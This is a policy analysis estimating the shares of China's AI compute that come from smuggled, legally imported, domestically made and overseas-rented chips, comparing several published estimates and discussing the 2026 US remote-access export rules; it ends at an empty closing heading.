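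Memory that entered China after the deadline is easier to classify. Patel and colleagues describe how two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips with valuable HBM attached. Epoch AI treats sharp rises in the distributors' revenue as smuggling and converts them to a volume of memory at $15 per gigabyte. Its estimate for 2025 implies about $450 million of smuggled memory, with a fifth going to companies other than Huawei. Epoch AI calls this highly speculative. A distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons, and Patel and colleagues believed by September 2025 that this route had closed.

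### Counting illicit parts

A TSMC die inside an Ascend doesn't count as a smuggled chip here, because Huawei finished the chip in China. A count of all illicitly obtained compute would have to include it. Since the die does the arithmetic, it makes sense to count all of the chip's H100e as illicit. Under ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025, the result of that count depends on how many Ascends contain TSMC dies.

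| Share of Huawei's compute from TSMC dies | Huawei compute counted as illicit (H100e) | With smuggled chips (H100e) | Share of in-country compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 452,000 | 25% |
| Half | 350,000 | 802,000 | 44% |
| 84% | 589,000 | 1,041,000 | 57% |
| All | 701,000 | 1,153,000 | 63% |

If TSMC supplied more than half of the dies, roughly 45 to 60 percent of the compute in China was obtained illicitly, about twice the share from smuggled finished chips. Smuggled memory would add little to the total for 2025, since most of it probably went into 910Cs that also have TSMC dies.

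Memory matters more in 2026, when Huawei is using up its last TSMC dies. In Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei uses smuggled HBM to make 80,000 950DTs. Smuggled HBM also makes another 150,000 910Cs possible indirectly, because it leaves more of the stockpiled memory for 2026. Together, these chips account for about 155,000 H100e, or 18 percent of the year's output. The other 280,000 910Cs use memory that reached China before the deadline, although some may contain TSMC dies.

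The number of smuggled chips measures how well the US government controls the trade in finished accelerators, while the broader count also reflects its controls on manufacturing. The TSMC dies were largely a one-time gain because TSMC has stopped supplying them, whereas a network that smuggles finished servers can keep operating as long as it can find hardware and buyers.

### Performance on paper and in use

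Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than their H100e ratings suggest. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance, although it is rated at 76 or 77 percent. Blablová and Rahman take the 60 percent as a fraction of the H100's theoretical maximum, which would mean the 910C reaches about 80 percent of its own maximum. The H100 typically reaches only 70 to 75 percent of its maximum, so this seems unlikely for a chip with weaker software. If DeepSeek was instead comparing the two chips in actual use, the 910C reaches a little under 60 percent of its maximum.

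Applying the 60 percent figure directly would reduce the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's total from 499,000 to 390,000 H100e and raise the smuggled share of in-country compute from 25 to about 26 percent. If every Ascend were counted at half its rating, the share would be 31 percent.

Tests of single chips can miss problems that arise in large training runs lasting weeks. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has been used and refined for more than fifteen years. Developers often say that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, crashes frequently and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them adapt their code. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

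Software can greatly affect the speed of any chip. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Lowering performance estimates for Huawei's chips by a fixed percentage would therefore be misleading, since the speed lost to software depends on the task and on how much work engineers have put into the software for it.

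Chinese companies have trained models on domestic chips. In January 2024, the speech-recognition company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Huawei has trained models on several thousand of its Ascend chips, far fewer than the largest training runs use. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li 2026) describes a similar division across the market.

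Huawei is trying to make its chips easier to program. Earlier Ascends required a style of code that was incompatible with software written for Nvidia's chips, and the 950 adds hardware for the style that CUDA uses. Chinese developers also have a strong reason to find and fix faults in CANN, because they can't get enough Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, but judges it years behind for now.

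The H100e rating can also underrate Ascend chips because it leaves out memory speed. The 910C's memory is about as fast as an H100's, and the 950DT's is somewhat faster. The chips in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast equal 880,000 H100s by the H100e rating, but about 1.2 million by memory speed alone. Memory speed may be the better measure for decoding, although Huawei's software would still lose some of the advantage.

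### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs over a fast network, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 Blackwell chips. On paper, the CloudMatrix has about 290 H100e and the Nvidia system about 180. But the CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips, and each can send data to the others at only 0.4 terabytes a second, compared with 0.9 for each Nvidia chip.

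Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, up from 384 in a CloudMatrix. All the chips in a CloudMatrix can communicate at full speed at once, but Huawei can't achieve that with thousands. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Chips in the same rack communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested. Huawei's advertised speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, so buyers can't tell from it how fast the data will reach another chip.

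The design suits mixture-of-experts models better than some others. These models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Operators can spread the experts over a large system so that each chip holds less of the model. The messages between chips are mostly tiny, so the speed of each link matters less than how many messages a chip can handle. If the software keeps most of the traffic local, a SuperPoD could partly make up for the weakness of its chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but says there is too little evidence from commercial use to know how much they compensate for the weaker chips.

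Larger systems also use more power and have more cables, switches and optical parts that can fail. Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-chip racks. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions another approach, LogicFolding, in which Huawei stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI doesn't expect it in an Ascend chip before 2030.

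Linking chips can let developers use a larger share of the chips' compute, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. All 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast would fill about 130 SuperPoDs, with none left for smaller systems.

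## Chips Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can use chips they aren't allowed to import by renting them in other countries. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute they rent or control abroad is 1,026,000 H100e, more than any of the other three supplies. This estimate is also the least certain of the four, because the companies that own the servers rarely disclose who uses them.

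Nscale, a British cloud company, rents over 2,000 Nvidia B200s in a Norwegian data centre to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance's engineers can send code and data to the servers and receive the results over a network, while the chips stay in Norway. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Morales (2026) reports that Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Even so, Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

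### Why renting has been legal

US export controls developed to regulate items that move from one country or user to another, but renting a server does not move it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

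The controls on chip sales to Chinese companies apply wherever the buyer operates. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that they cover any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The seller of the B200s didn't need a licence because Nscale has them and ByteDance only rents them, but it would have needed one if Spring had bought them and installed them in Norway itself.

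A company can pass this test and still be close to its Chinese customers. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Lending money doesn't make Alibaba the parent company, so Megaspeed could still count as Singaporean. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. If investigators decided Megaspeed was really Chinese, the sales to it would have needed licences.

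### The main arrangements

Most of the large known deals are in Southeast Asia. The biggest is probably ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, the American cloud company, in Johor in southern Malaysia. This cluster is the largest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate and could eventually reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or 625,000 H100e. It is much less clear how much of it was running by the end of 2025, and only that part counts toward the stock at that date. ByteDance also gets leading Nvidia chips through Aolani Cloud, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that ChinaTalk cites.

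Chip counts are available for some other deals. Megaspeed bought its servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and Nvidia's first audit found about 86,000 of its chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that lets Tencent use 15,000 B200s owned by a Japanese cloud company. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* says the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nscale has about $3 billion of deals with Chinese companies, including one for 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia for Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

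| Customer | Provider | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and others | Megaspeed | About 86,000, mix uncertain | 86,000 to 215,000 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |
| INF Tech | Indonesian data centre | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, in Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Over 5,000 |

The low end of the range for Megaspeed assumes that all its chips are Hoppers, and the high end assumes that they are all Blackwells. These deals add up to 150,000 to 280,000 H100e, far below any estimate of the total. The rest must come mostly from clusters without a public chip count, especially the one in Johor, and from unreported deals.

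Even when a provider is known, most of its deals may be hidden. Tencent's Japanese deal works out to $80,000 a chip. At that price, Nscale's $3 billion would rent about 37,500 chips, more than four times the number in the two Nscale deals above. The comparison is rough because the contracts may differ in length.

Renting is also popular partly because of the price. Tencent is paying about $32,000 per H100e to rent, while dealers in smuggled chips have quoted around $50,000. Buyers of smuggled chips keep them, but have to house and power them, and repair them without Nvidia's help.

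Smaller users are even harder to detect. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud. The university's use came to light only because Reuters reporters searched Chinese procurement documents. Private companies don't publish such documents, so reporters couldn't find their cloud use this way.

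### From known deals to a total

ChinaTalk's estimate comes from another Monte Carlo simulation. It sets a range for each known project, starting with the Johor cluster and the sites that Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia. It adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. The range is narrow where the number of chips is confirmed, as at INF Tech. A multiplier then allows for undiscovered rentals. The 90% interval is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

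*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the 670,000 H100e that reporters have found Chinese companies renting. The upper bound is all the compute available for commercial rent, about 9 million H100e. To get the upper bound, King starts with the about 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting compute reserved for American frontier labs leaves 11 million, and sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" leaves 9 million.

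The ceiling would be correct only if Chinese companies rented every available chip, but it is useful for judging the other estimates. The floor of 670,000 is about 7 percent of the rental market, ChinaTalk's median is 11 percent, and the top of its interval is 20 percent. One fifth of the world's rentable AI compute seems a lot for Chinese customers, but ChinaTalk could not rule it out because none of the four major American cloud companies would say how much of their compute serves companies based in China. King thinks the true figure is probably near the floor if the reports are accurate.

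Estimates of rented compute are no more certain than estimates of smuggled compute, even though the range is narrower. The top of ChinaTalk's interval is three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling. Researchers can check a smuggling estimate against indictments, seller counts and customs data, but renting chips abroad is legal and produces no Chinese customs records or prosecutions. The width of ChinaTalk's interval therefore depends heavily on the multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which has almost no evidence behind it. If ChinaTalk began with roughly the same known deals as King, its median implies that about a third of rented compute is undiscovered, while Epoch AI assumes three quarters for smuggling. A lower share makes sense for a legal business, but nobody has measured either.

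The best outside check is a ChinaTalk estimate of how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. It also comes to about 2.8 million H100e for all four supplies together, and its author did not know the supply-side result in advance. Subtracting ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China leaves about 1 million for rented chips. But any error in the other figures changes this remainder. Using Epoch AI's median for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's, for example, lowers it to about 780,000. The ChinaTalk author also says that the demand-side estimate involves more guesswork than the supply-side one, and that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

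According to Carnegie, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, but some of the data centres haven't been built yet. Rented chips should be counted only from when they start running until the contract ends, whereas a chip that a company has smuggled into its own building stays in the count.

King says rented chips could already add over 60 percent to China's compute, and ChinaTalk's figure would add at least 80 percent. Those percentages imply a base of about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e, close to the total for legally imported and domestic chips without smuggled ones. If the base includes smuggled chips, as ChinaTalk's in-country total does, the increase falls to 37 percent for 670,000 rented H100e and 56 percent for 1,026,000.

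### Can a company train a model from another country?

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs "due to latency requirements". Latency is the time data takes to travel from one place to another. If ChinaTalk were right, the roughly one million H100e abroad would be useful mainly for running models that have already been trained.

The distance between China and Johor would slow training only if a company split one run between them. During training, thousands of chips must exchange results at every step, so delays between those chips matter a great deal. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Johor, thousands of times longer than between servers in the same hall, so splitting a run between the two cities would be very slow with ordinary methods. If the whole run takes place in Johor, the company's engineers in China only need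 to send the code and training data, watch the run, and download the model at the end. A dataset of 20 trillion tokens takes up roughly 80 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in about 18 hours.

A reader made much the same point in a comment under ChinaTalk's article, adding that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. This is plausible but depends on the data. A company could train a model abroad on public web pages without sending out any Chinese user's records. It would have more trouble training on its customers' conversations or answering Chinese users' questions from a foreign server. The reader gave no evidence of how strictly Chinese officials apply the rules.

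Chinese companies' behaviour counts against the latency claim. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models, according to Carnegie. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, has looked for capacity in Europe, mainly to run models, but it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

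Cluster size is a more serious limit, because a company can't combine small rentals in ten countries into one efficient training run. But the known clusters are large enough to be useful. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about ten days at peak speed, or perhaps a month in practice. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, if they are all in one place, could complete it in less than two days at peak speed.

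### Chips that could be counted twice

A server that inspectors can't find may have been smuggled into China, or it may be running in a data centre they didn't visit, possibly rented to a Chinese company. According to The Information, as quoted by Grunewald, Megaspeed bought chips and either rented them to Chinese customers from Southeast Asia or shipped them into China. No chip should count towards both the smuggled and the rented totals.

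Some chips could be counted as both smuggled and rented, because researchers estimate the two supplies separately and from different evidence. Epoch AI's smuggling cases include "diverted or missing chips", while estimates of renting include an allowance for undiscovered clusters. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed (about 111,000 H100e) could be counted in both. Counting all of them twice would overstate ChinaTalk's total for accessible compute by about 4 percent.

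Misclassifying these chips has a much larger effect on the smuggling estimate, because Epoch AI scales up the known cases to allow for undetected ones. At a detection rate of 25 percent, each H100e wrongly treated as smuggled adds 3.2 H100e to the simplified total. If all the missing Megaspeed chips were being rented out in Southeast Asia, counting them as smuggled would add about 355,000 H100e of smuggling that the case doesn't support.

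The Supermicro case has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Any servers that stayed in Thailand and were used by Chinese customers over a network count as rented compute, even if the buyer lied to get them.

Chinese companies can also rent chips inside China. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are right and the servers entered China without a licence, these rented chips are smuggled.

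### The 2026 restrictions

American officials tried several ways of restricting remote access in 2026. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

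In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the enforcement arm of BIS began a review within days. Officials were listing countries with black markets that send chips to China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement team because remote access was not illegal.

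Nvidia acted before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. If the quota applied to revenue, ByteDance's business alone would have caused Nscale to miss it in 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its own rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Exporters need a licence if they knowingly supply chips to data centres that do significant business with Chinese customers, and operators need one if they start serving such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS will decide applications case by case.

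"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that also determines whether a single chip needs a licence, summed across all chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 300 B200s. INF Tech's cluster is more than seven times the threshold. Splitting the work between sites would not help providers much, because Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies across data centres networked to work as one. Providers would need about 1,350 separate sites to supply ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000 H100e without crossing the threshold.

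Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have a little longer: 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next chips, but less so for one that already has all the hardware it needs. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so operators may also have to worry about past conduct.

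The exemption for commercial recommender systems could leave a large gap. These systems choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, and they are central to ByteDance's business. The same B200 can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, so BIS would need reliable information about what the customer was running, not just who the customer was.

The rule also restricts exports and transfers within foreign countries, not cloud services directly, so it seems not to cover chips that an American cloud company buys and installs in the United States, even if a Chinese company rents them. The Remote Access Security Act could cover these rentals. Without it, some Chinese demand may move from Malaysia to American data centres, which would leave the amount of rented compute much the same.

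If BIS refused most licences and foreign operators complied, Chinese companies could lose much of their rented compute within months, whereas no export rule can take away chips already in China. If BIS approved most licences, the main effect would be that applicants had to tell the US government how much compute they supply and to whom.

The rule could increase or reduce smuggling. Companies that lose access abroad will have more reason to buy smuggled chips, as they did when the H20 ban cut off a legal supply. But the rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and several of the largest alleged smuggling schemes went through those countries. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). So Oracle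 could ship chips to Johor without a country licence, but it would still need permission to rent large numbers of them to ByteDance.

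## The smuggled share under different ways of counting

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI nearly agree on how much AI compute was in mainland China at the end of 2025, but disagree on how much of it was smuggled. The table gives their estimates in H100e.

| Supply | ChinaTalk median | ChinaTalk 90% interval | Epoch AI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 660,000 |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | about 1,200,000 with domestic |
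| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | (included above) |
| **In-country total** | 1,816,000 | | about 1,860,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | no estimate |
| **Accessible total** | 2,842,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 | |

By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips make up 25 percent of in-country compute and 16 percent of accessible compute. By Epoch AI's figures, they make up 35 percent of in-country compute (660,000 ÷ 1,860,000).

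The 1.2 million figure is inferred from Epoch AI's rounded numbers, so it could be anywhere from about 1.1 million to 1.3 million, which would put the share between 34 and 38 percent. Epoch AI describes the share as "roughly a third".

Most of the difference between 25 and 35 percent comes from the smuggling estimates. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's 660,000 raises the share from 25 to 33 percent. Also using Epoch AI's lower figure for legal and domestic chips adds the remaining two or three points.

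Epoch AI has no estimate for rented chips, but adding ChinaTalk's estimate to Epoch AI's in-country total gives an accessible share of 23 percent. King's lower bound for rented chips, 670,000 H100e, gives an accessible share of 18 percent with ChinaTalk's figures and 26 percent with Epoch AI's. King's upper bound of 9 million H100e would cut both shares to single digits, but only if Chinese companies rented all the capacity that King calculates US cloud providers had left after serving American labs.

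### Why medians do not simply add or divide

The sum of the medians is probably not the median total, because smuggling and renting could both be far above their medians but not nearly as far below. If both follow lognormal distributions, the median total is about 2.9 million H100e, and the 2.84 million we get by adding the medians is close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

ChinaTalk's interval for the total is too wide, like its interval for smuggling, because ChinaTalk added the four low ends together to get the low end and the four high ends together to get the high end. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval is roughly 2.2 to 3.9 million.

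Division is safer, at least for medians. Suppose smuggled compute is equally likely to be 200,000, 400,000 or 1.2 million H100e, and the rest of China's compute is exactly 1.2 million. The three possible shares are 14, 25 and 50 percent. The median amount of smuggling, 400,000, gives the median share, 25 percent. But the average amount, 600,000, gives a share of 33 percent, while the average of the three shares is 30 percent.

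An interval for the smuggled share should account for uncertainty in total compute as well as in smuggled compute. Using ChinaTalk's ranges and assuming independent errors, the 90% interval is about 11 to 47 percent of in-country compute and 6 to 34 percent of accessible compute. Epoch AI's figures imply a range of 19 to 57 percent, but this accounts only for uncertainty about smuggling, so the full interval would be slightly wider.

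Epoch AI's interval also gives a rough idea of how likely the more extreme shares are. If its estimate is roughly lognormal and the other supplies come to 1.2 million H100e, there is about a one-in-eight chance that smuggled chips made up most of the compute in China, and about a one-in-six chance that they made up less than a quarter.

Errors in the smuggling and renting estimates may be linked, because a chip that inspectors can't find could have been either smuggled or rented. If researchers have counted too many of these chips as smuggled, they have probably counted too few as rented. Reclassifying a chip changes the smuggled share but not the total compute China can access.

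### Smuggled and rented chips together

Adding the two supplies avoids that problem, because a missing chip that Chinese companies use counts once, wherever it is. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". That is consistent with ChinaTalk's medians, which give 52 percent, or 45 percent with King's lower bound for renting.

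The "almost half" figure is much less informative about smuggling alone. Suppose it means 48 percent, and legal and domestic chips total 1,364,000 H100e, as ChinaTalk estimates. Smuggled and rented chips would then total about 1.26 million. If ChinaTalk is right about renting, only about 230,000 of that is smuggled, or 9 percent of accessible compute. If King's lower bound is right, about 590,000 is smuggled, or 22 percent. These calculations use the stock at the end of 2025. Huawei had added several hundred thousand H100e by November 2026, so a combined share near half at that date would require more smuggled or rented chips.

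### Shares of one year's supply

Estimates for a single year can differ greatly from estimates for the stock. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the inference compute (range 1 to 30 percent). Their comparison covers smuggled chips, Huawei's Ascends and the 1 million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped that year.

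The shares are low largely because of how Grunewald and Fist counted the Ascends. They started from reports that TSMC had made 2 to 3 million dies for Huawei. They assumed a quarter of the chips would fail in packaging and calculated that the dies could become 750,000 to 1,125,000 Ascend 910Cs. At 0.77 H100e each, that is about 580,000 to 870,000 H100e. The H20s add 150,000, and the smuggled chips in their model come to about 103,000. Before counting any dies from SMIC, the smuggled share is 9 to 12 percent, which is close to their 10 percent.

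But Huawei had not yet turned most of those dies into chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it produced 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the weaker 910B, or about 180,000 H100e. Counting the stored dies makes sense for judging export controls on manufacturing, but nobody can train a model on them, so the table below counts only finished chips.

| New compute in China (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
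| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 159,000 | 480,000 |
| Legal H20s | 163,000 | 60,000 |
| Huawei Ascends | 180,000 | 555,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 60,000 | 145,000 |
| **Total** | 562,000 | 1,240,000 |
| **Smuggled share** | 28% | 39% |

The 2025 figure for other Chinese chips is IDC's count of about 840,000 cards multiplied by 0.17 H100e per card, the average in ChinaTalk's tally. The 2024 figure is the rest of that tally, so it may include a few older chips.

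With Grunewald and Fist's own smuggling estimate, the 2024 share is 20 percent, twice their published figure for training. With ChinaTalk's estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025, that year's share is 29 percent. Under either set of estimates, the share rose between the two years even though Huawei's output tripled, because smuggling grew about as fast and legal imports fell by more than half.

### How the missing H200s change 2026

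After Washington agreed in December 2025 to license H200 sales to China, there was good reason to expect legal imports to dominate in 2026. If China had gained 800,000 H100e that year, for example, licensed H200s might have supplied 480,000 (60 percent), Ascends 240,000 (30 percent) and smuggled chips 80,000 (10 percent).

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November. If the smuggled amount and everything else in the example stay the same, the total falls to 360,000 H100e and the smuggled share rises from 10 to 22 percent.

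Huawei's output changes the result again, because 240,000 H100e is far too low a figure for its 2026 production. Epoch AI forecasts 880,000, and the other Chinese chipmakers would add about 130,000 if they sold as much in the second half of the year as in the first. Together with 40,000 H200s, that brings the supply that wasn't smuggled to about 1,050,000 H100e. The smuggled share then depends almost entirely on the amount smuggled.

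| Smuggled in 2026 (H100e) | Compared with 2025 (Epoch AI) | Share of the year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | one sixth | 7% |
| 240,000 | half | 19% |
| 480,000 | the same | 31% |
| 960,000 | double | 48% |

The share could still be 10 percent, but only if smuggling has fallen by about three quarters. Epoch AI notes that action against several large operations may have reduced the flow. The asking price for H200 servers in China tripled in the year to October, which suggests supply did not keep up with demand. But high prices give smugglers more reason to find new routes, and nobody has reported a collapse in the trade. The amount smuggled seems most likely to be between half of the 2025 amount and the full amount, which would make the share about a fifth to a third.

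The smuggled share of the stock would change little. Adding 240,000 to 480,000 smuggled H100e and 1,050,000 H100e from other sources to the stock gives a smuggled share of 22 to 28 percent at the end of 2026 on ChinaTalk's figures, and 29 to 34 percent on Epoch AI's.

### Counting memory speed instead of arithmetic

All the shares so far measure chips by arithmetic speed, but memory speed often matters more for inference. To generate each token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does only a couple of operations with each one. The processor therefore spends much of its time waiting for data, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains.

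Suppose the parameters a model uses for each token take up 40 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4 terabytes a second, so it can read those parameters 100 times a second and write at most 100 tokens a second for one user. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second and write about 84 tokens. By this measure the H20 is the better chip, although it does arithmetic only 15 percent as fast.

The next table measures ChinaTalk's in-country stock by multiplying the number of chips by their rated memory speed. ChinaTalk gives 4.8 TB a second for Nvidia's Hopper generation, but that is the H200's speed. The table uses 4.1 for smuggled Hoppers, which is the average if they are split evenly between H100s and H200s. Specifications for many of the smaller Chinese makers' chips are hard to find, so the table's figure of 1 TB a second for these makers is a guess.

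| Supply | Chips | Speed per chip (TB/s) | Total (thousand TB/s) | Share by memory speed | Share by H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 356,000 | 4.1 (Hopper), 8 (Blackwell) | 1,700 | 13% | 25% |
| Legal H20s | 1,495,000 | 4.0 | 6,000 | 46% | 12% |
| Other legal imports | 471,000 | 2.0 to 5.3 | 1,200 | 9% | 13% |
| Huawei Ascends | 1,250,000 | 1.6 (910B), 3.2 (910C) | 3,000 | 23% | 39% |
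| Other Chinese chips | 1,195,000 | 1.0 (assumed) | 1,200 | 9% | 11% |

On ChinaTalk's figures, the smuggled share falls from 25 percent when measured by arithmetic to 13 percent when measured by memory speed. With Epoch AI's estimate and mix of smuggled chips, and the other supplies unchanged, it would fall from 33 percent to about 17 percent. Halving or doubling the guess about smaller Chinese makers keeps the memory-speed share on ChinaTalk's figures between 12 and 14 percent.

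Nearly all of the change comes from the H20. It has about 27 TB a second of memory speed for every H100e of arithmetic, while the H100, B200 and Ascend 910C all have between 3 and 5. Without the H20s, smuggled chips would make up 24 percent of the stock by memory speed and 28 percent by arithmetic.

This probably also explains why Grunewald and Fist's 2024 share is lower for inference than for training. Counting their chips by memory speed gives a smuggled share of 6 to 7 percent, close to their median of 6 percent for inference.

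Memory speed is a good measure only when a chip serves few users at a time. Operators usually process many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. With 8-bit parameters, an H20 can produce about 37 tokens per reading before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with about 295 for an H100. On a busy service with short conversations, the H20 therefore loses most of its advantage. Long conversations restore some of it, because the chip must also read each user's stored context separately.

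In a benchmark described in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a system of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips produced about 49,000 tokens a second with 1,536 requests running at once, but about 800 with five. Each user, however, got 161 tokens a second in the smaller test and 32 in the larger one. An operator who wants fast answers and one who wants cheap answers could therefore rank the same chips differently.

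On ChinaTalk's figures, the smuggled share for inference as a whole is probably between 13 percent, measured by memory speed, and 25 percent, measured by arithmetic. A better measure would combine the two and include the links between chips. Li (2026) compares hardware this way for Epoch AI in *Inference Performance Index* and expresses the results in equivalents of the GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Nobody appears to have used the index to recount China's stock.

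The index may well favour smuggled chips more than a simple count of memory speed does. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold by the index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The newest hardware must therefore score much better on the index than its H100e rating suggests, and smugglers had switched to Blackwells by 2025. But some of the gain probably comes from systems that link 72 chips in one rack, which would be harder for smugglers to move and install than ordinary eight-chip servers.

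### Counting only the fastest chips

Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of China's best hardware. In ChinaTalk's in-country tally, only the H800 and the smuggled Hoppers and Blackwells do arithmetic at least as fast as an H100. The H800s come to 116,000 H100e and the smuggled chips to 452,000, which is 80 percent of the group's compute.

That figure depends heavily on the cutoff. The Ascend 910C, at 0.77 H100e, falls just below it. Including the 910Cs would add 499,000 H100e to the total and cut the smuggled share to 42 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to a developer who needs Nvidia's software for a large training run, and the 42 percent figure to one who can use Huawei's.

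The H100e also leaves out Blackwell chips' ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed, which Hopper chips can't do. If each Blackwell counted as 5 H100e instead of 2.5, the smuggled share of the whole in-country stock would rise from 25 to 31 percent on ChinaTalk's figures and from 35 to about 46 percent on Epoch AI's. Counting them this way would be fair only for work that tolerates 4-bit precision. ChinaTalk says that inference usually does and that developers have begun to train models with it.

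### Does China's use of compute fit the total?

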